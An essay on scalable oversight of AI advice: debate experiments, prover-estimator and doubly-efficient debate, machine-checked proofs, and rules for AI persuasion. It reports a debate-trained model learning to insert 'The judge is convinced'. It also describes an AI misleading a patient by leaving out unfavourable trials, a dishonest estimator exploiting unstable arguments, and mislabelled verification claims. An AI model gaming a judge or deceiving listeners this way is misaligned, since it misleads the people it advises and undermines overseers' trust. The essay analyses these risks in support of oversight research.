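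However, two copies of a model can be equally skilled overall and still differ in how well they argue for their assigned sides. Developers had trained the models in Khan's experiment to be helpful and honest, which may have made them worse at defending false answers. If so, the judges succeeded partly because the models defended false answers poorly, and they would succeed less often against a model that lied more fluently. The experiment with human debaters is reassuring here, because debate students are practiced at defending whichever side they get.

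Judges also make mistakes that have little to do with the evidence. Michael and colleagues examined the debates that judges got wrong. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 8%, rhetoric or style had swayed the judge. AI judges can be easier to sway. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained without an opponent learned to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Letting the first debater answer its opponent's criticism partly made up for a weaker judge.

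Some judgements fall between responding to reasons and responding to the debater's skill. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study usually turned against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, and the researchers suspect the judges also gave more weight to claims the opponent had failed to refute. This is a sensible use of higher-order evidence, and Goldman recommends something similar to novices who hear two experts disagree. But an opponent's failure to refute a claim supports it only if the opponent could have refuted it had it been false.

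Researchers could measure the effect of reasons more directly by changing the evidence and keeping the style the same. They could edit a story so that the other answer became correct, then adapt the debate with as little rewording as possible. Judges who respond to reasons should change their verdict. Researchers could also keep the evidence the same but rewrite the stronger case clumsily and the weaker one elegantly, which should not change those judges' verdict. In the patient's case, they could change the trial report so that the people who dropped out of the trial were no sicker than those who stayed. The opponent's objection would then fail, and the patient should accept the recommendation again even if the opponent argued just as well.

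## Should AI persuade only with claims people can check?

A rule that AI may persuade only with claims people can check would be too strict in general, because many true and useful conclusions have no support that a layperson can verify. It would also be too weak if it were applied to each claim separately, because a misleading case can consist entirely of true claims that anyone can look up. A better policy for advice is to let an AI state its conclusion and say which parts the listener can't verify, without pressing her to agree.

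An opposing AI helps only listeners who can tell a valid objection from an invalid one. One way around this is to restrict the persuading AI, so that it may try to change a person's belief only through claims that person can verify with the time, knowledge and tools she has.

Being able to check a claim gives people little protection if they don't check it, except that a persuader takes a risk by lying about things people might look up.

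### Statements, inferences and the whole case

An argument can be checkable in three ways:

- **Checkable statements:** the listener can establish each factual claim, such as how many people took part in a trial.
- **Checkable inferences:** she can establish that each step follows from the steps it relies on.
- **A checkable whole:** she can establish that the argument, taken together, gives good support to its conclusion.

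Individual statements and inferences are often locally checkable, meaning the listener can verify each one without following the whole argument. But an argument made only of such parts may still be uncheckable as a whole.

Suppose the AI system rewrites its sixty-step argument so that the patient can check any one step, including the facts behind it, in half an hour. Checking all sixty would take her thirty hours, and she has to choose a treatment tomorrow. The system has used only claims she can check, but she still can't find out in time whether the argument is sound.

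Thirty free hours wouldn't completely solve the problem either. The recommendation depends on inferences such as "most of these trials favour the first treatment, so it is probably better". That is reasonable only if the system hasn't left out trials that found the opposite, and she can't tell whether it has by checking the trials it cites.

### How true claims can add up to a false picture

Suppose twenty trials of equal size have compared the two treatments. Each trial has a 60% chance of favouring whichever treatment is really better. Eight trials favoured the first treatment and twelve favoured the second. Each trial in favour of the first treatment multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each trial against it divides them by 1.5. If the patient started undecided and saw all twenty, her confidence in the first treatment should be

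1 / (1 + 1.5⁴) ≈ 16%.

Now suppose the system tells her only about the eight favourable trials. She looks up each one and finds that the system described it accurately. If she takes these to be all the trials, her confidence should be

1.5⁸ / (1.5⁸ + 1) ≈ 96%.

She checked every claim she heard, and all of them were true, but she is now 80 points too confident. GPT-4o's accurate arguments for conspiracy theories probably worked in a similar way.

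One fix is to require the system to say that these are all the trials, so that leaving any out would be a lie. But this is much harder to check than whether a trial exists, which the patient can confirm by finding the report. To confirm that there are no others, she would have to search everywhere. A public register that listed every trial before it began would help, because she could count the entries. But most subjects have no such register, and even in medicine, trials are not the only relevant evidence.

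So the rule protects people only if it applies to whole cases, which a layperson can rarely verify alone. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a long argument trustworthy when people check only a small part of it.

### How prover-estimator debate works

An obfuscated argument defeats ordinary debate because the opponent has to find the flaw and can't. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the opponent an easier job, which is to say how likely each part of the argument is to be right. The July 2026 version of their paper sets out the procedure for a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob, both of them AI systems:

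1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice is more likely to earn a small initial reward if Bob's probability favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into a few smaller claims whose answers would settle it.
4. Bob estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and how likely they are to be true or false together.
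5. These estimates imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice named, she wins the difference from him on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
6. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with that claim for higher stakes.
7. In the last round, a person judges one very small claim directly, and the verdict replaces Bob's new estimates.

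Suppose Alice claims that the second treatment is better, and Bob gives this a 50% probability. Alice says 50% is too low and splits her claim into three parts that must all be true: the system included the right trials, it used the right correction, and the results apply to someone of the patient's age. If Bob gives each part 90% and treats them as independent, his answers imply a probability of about 73% for the whole claim. This contradicts his original 50%, so Alice wins about 23 points.

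If Bob gives each part 80%, the parts together imply about 51%, so he has been almost consistent and Alice wins very little. But if she knows that the correction is right, she can pick that part and say that 80% is too low. She then wins whether Bob raises his estimates in a later round or keeps them too low until a person judges a claim he doubted.

Now suppose that exactly one of Alice's sixty steps is wrong and neither of them knows which. She divides the steps into four groups of fifteen. Bob says that exactly one group contains an error, so her conclusion fails, and that each group has a 75% chance of being sound. Alice picks a group and says that 75% is too low. If the group turns out to be sound, which happens three times in four, she wins 25 points. If it doesn't, she loses 75. On average she gains nothing, and Bob doesn't have to find the error.

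### Completeness, soundness and stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main properties of this game. One is completeness, which means that an honest prover can win. If Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly and has a stable way of splitting the question, she can expect at least a certain reward, however powerful Bob is.

Soundness means that Alice doesn't gain on average by being dishonest. However she plays, there is an estimator, using not much more computing power than she does, that can hold her average reward to about what she could have got by always being right, multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 70% of the time, the estimator can hold her to about 70% of that reward.

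An argument is stable if small errors about its parts can cause only small errors about its conclusion. The formal definition sets this limit with a number, ρ. If each part has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ% chance of changing, even if the errors fall in the most damaging pattern.

In an argument that is a chain of sixty steps, every step must be right. But if forty of sixty trials favour a treatment, at least ten of those forty would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion that most trials favour it.

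| Chance that each part is wrong | Highest possible chance that the chain fails | Highest possible chance that the majority changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 60% | 4% |
| 5% | 100% | 20% |

The chain does worst when its errors never coincide, because each error then spoils a different case. With a 1% error rate, an average of 0.4 of the forty favourable trials are wrong, so even in the majority's worst case, where errors occur ten at a time, ten are wrong together at most 4% of the time. The chain therefore has a ρ of 60 and the majority a ρ of 4. Splitting the chain into groups first doesn't help, because the errors grow again in every round.

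An argument in which only one step matters is stable in this sense. If Bob is 30 points wrong about that step, he is also 30 points wrong about the conclusion, so Alice can take the debate straight to that step. The patient's argument would be stable if everything except the disputed correction were well supported, but the person judging the last round would still have to understand the correction. An argument is unstable when it has many steps and an error in any one of them could make the conclusion wrong.

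### Why a sound argument can lose

A dishonest Bob can exploit an unstable argument. Suppose all sixty steps of a chain are right, but Bob says the conclusion is only 40% likely and each step is 99% likely. These figures are consistent with a 60% chance of exactly one error, equally likely to be at any step. Bob is 60 percentage points wrong about the conclusion but only one point wrong about each step, so Alice can win very little by picking a step.

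An honest Bob might give the same figures for a chain that really could contain a hidden error. The method can't distinguish the two situations, so it rejects the argument in both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake. An honest prover needs only one stable argument for a conclusion, and training would encourage it to use that argument. For some true conclusions, though, the prover may not be able to find one.

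Even specialists in checking arguments can miss a flaw in their own proof. An earlier preprint of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one thing given another). The corrected version uses each part's overall probability instead. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the error.

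The corrected theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but the proof's procedure for constructing one requires already knowing the right answers, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The bound on how much computation Bob needs also grows about eightfold with each extra part in a split, so Alice has to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

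The guarantee also holds only on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the rewards encourage the prover to answer correctly, not that a judge can tell who is right in every debate. So if the method worked, it would give the patient a reason to trust the system that wrote her sixty steps, but it would not let her check them.

### Writing out every step

In doubly-efficient debate, an earlier method by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, an AI writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An opposing AI disputes one step, and a person judges only that step.

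*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search for studies, discard those with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results. Where a step needs human judgement, such as deciding whether a flaw is clear, the AI predicts what a person would say, and its opponent can challenge any of these predictions. The number of questions people must answer stays the same however long the review is, and the honest AI needs little more computing power than the task requires.

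This treatment rules out obfuscated arguments, because the opponent can check every step in turn. But a model might reach its answer through shortcuts learned from an enormous amount of text, and an argument without those shortcuts could be far too long to write. If the model is allowed to use them as steps, the argument could again contain flaws that neither side can find.

One proposed remedy is to let the opponent test the AI on similar problems whose answers the opponent already knows. For example, if an AI claims that a huge number has no factors in a certain range, its opponent could multiply two large primes and ask the AI to factor the result. If the AI can't, there is little reason to believe its claim about the range. The post says this approach works in some cases and fails in others.

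Prover-verifier training changes how a model writes instead of adding an opponent to the conversation. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues described a version that trains a model to write solutions a weaker checker can follow. This could make some otherwise uncheckable arguments checkable. But a solution that is clear to the checker may not be clear to the patient. And if the checker is bad at spotting errors, the training could reward solutions that only appear clear, and people already mistake the appearance of clarity for understanding.

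### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a small program, called the kernel, can test against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others.

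A machine-checked proof still requires trust, mostly that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd number or two". A computer would correctly certify the trivial proof, but the original problem would remain unsolved.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, covering 372 groups of related results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of many of the proofs, with more to follow. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

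The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts used. OpenAI revised fourteen more. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI or outside experts found the sign error.

Mathematicians disagreed about the value of the release. Michael Douglas of Harvard said it began a new era. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant, only one of which had a machine-checked proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Some manuscripts were very hard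 to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't make sense of the solution to one of his favourite problems.

Even the results with Lean proofs needed more checking. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This check is easier for some results than others. Leech et al. see little room for a mistake in the statement of one result about the Riemann zeta function, because it is nine lines long and uses an existing definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library.

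### When the certificate and the explanation differ

OpenAI had run into a related problem in September, when it announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. It published a written proof and a computer-checkable version in Lean. But *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that an estimate in the written proof was stronger than the one in the Lean code, so the code couldn't guarantee that the written proof was correct.

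The result may well be right. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, whose team compared the written argument with the code, thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. But anyone who trusted the written argument because a computer had checked "the proof" was relying on a check of something else. An AI adviser could mislead a patient in the same way by attaching a valid certificate to an explanation that the certificate doesn't cover.

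The best example of a well-founded certificate came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude's help, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced a day later that the proof was correct because it met four conditions:

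- experts had carefully vetted the formal statement, which was already in Mathlib
- dozens of people had compiled the code successfully
- two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement
- several independent programs accepted the proof.

No human could read all 17 million lines of the argument, but there was excellent evidence that it was sound. People only had to understand a short statement and how reliable the checkers were.

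But they don't have to understand why the theorem is true. A committee of physicists checked that the formal statement of another OpenAI result, on the Yang-Mills equations of particle physics, matched the problem. But Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Their confidence came from the formal check, not from following the written argument, so it was much like justified trust in an expert.

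### What a computer could check for the patient

A computer could check the calculations in the patient's sixty steps. It could also check that the statistical correction works if the people who left the trial were no sicker than those who stayed, but it couldn't check whether that assumption is true. The faulty version of her argument could therefore come with a valid certificate showing that the recommended treatment is better if the assumption holds.

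The certificate would still help. If forty of the sixty steps were calculations, people would have only twenty left to judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar division, with debaters supplying Lean proofs for mathematical claims and using prover-estimator debate for the rest. This makes sense because mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, which makes them unstable, while a conclusion drawn from many separate experiments often doesn't depend on every one of them.

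### The cost of silence

If an AI could persuade the patient only with arguments she could check completely, no hidden error could mislead her as long as she did the checking. This protection wouldn't depend on the system's motives, so it would cover both accidental and deliberate errors. The rule would also stop an AI from making claims faster than its listener could check them.

But the rule would also prevent an AI from giving good advice that people cannot check. Suppose 100 patients each choose between two treatments, and an AI would recommend the better one to 90 of them. It can give 20 of the patients an argument they can check, and it is right for all 20. It has to stay silent with the other 80, who guess, so 40 of them choose correctly. In total, 60 patients choose the better treatment under the rule, whereas 90 would if they all followed the AI.

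But if the company that runs the system earned more from the worse treatments, the system might be right in only 30 of those 80 cases. Following it would then produce 50 good choices, and the rule would be better. The rule therefore makes sense when an AI would be right less often than people's own guesses on the questions they can't check.

The rule could also distort people's beliefs by favouring facts that are easy to verify. The patient can confirm that the first treatment is cheaper and takes one tablet a day instead of three. She can't confirm that the second treatment prevents more deaths, because that depends on the statistical correction. An AI that obeyed the rule could argue for the first treatment but not the second, so she could get a badly one-sided picture even though every claim was true and checkable.

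Someone would also have to decide what each listener can check. A statistician could check more of a medical argument than most patients could, so the rule would let an AI tell the statistician more, and the people with the least knowledge would get the least advice. Listeners' own estimates of what they can check would be unreliable, and few people would agree to be tested on spotting planted errors before asking a question.

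### Informing without urging

A less restrictive policy would let the system tell someone its conclusion but not try to make her accept it. The system could tell the patient which treatment it thinks is better, how confident it is and why, and it could answer her questions and correct her misunderstandings. But it wouldn't choose facts for their effect on her, repeat its case after she had understood it, or keep producing new arguments until she agreed.

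Developers could apply this policy in training by not rewarding a model for getting people to agree with it. Evaluators could test it by having people reject the model's advice and observing how the model responds. If it kept changing its arguments without new information about the person's situation, it would probably be urging.

However, even a bare answer persuaded some people to accept a false conclusion in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, though far fewer than a conversation did. Informing people without trying to persuade them would therefore do less harm when the AI was wrong, but it would probably also help less when the AI was right. This protection could harm a patient if she rejected good advice because the system didn't press her.

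An AI system could label its claims to show a user which ones she can verify, which ones a specialist could verify, and which ones nobody has verified. She could then see how much of the advice she had to take on trust. OpenAI did something similar with its AI-generated mathematical manuscripts. It warned that results without Lean proofs could contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The warning gave mathematicians some idea where to look for errors, though Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified results first.

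The manuscripts also show how labels can go wrong. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof that depends on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. A computer could check every line of a proof that assumed those results, and the conclusion would still be uncertain. A label for a conclusion must therefore account for everything the conclusion depends on. The Navier-Stokes proof shows that a label must also say exactly which text or code someone has checked.

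A label that reads only "you cannot verify this" wouldn't help the patient tell good advice from bad, because it would be equally true of the sound argument and the faulty one. It should lower her confidence in both. She would learn more from a label that described a check, such as "This recommendation would change if sicker people left the trial. A hospital statistician can compare the two groups using the trial report." The statistician would give different answers for the sound and faulty versions, even though the patient couldn't have found the error herself.

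A dishonest system could mislabel its claims, but some labels are easier to test than the argument they describe. The patient can check whether a figure is on the cited page, and she can ask for the names of the independent specialists said to have approved the correction. She still couldn't tell whether the system had left out the most important assumption, so specialists would need to check samples of the labels as well as the advice.

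The strict rule fits best where people lose little by hearing less from an AI. A company that uses AI to sell a product or campaign for a candidate can reasonably be required to make a case its listeners can check in the time they have, because the company has an interest in their decision and they can get information elsewhere. The patient, however, asked for advice and has to choose one of the treatments, so a recommendation with honest labels and a specialist to consult would usually be better for her than silence.
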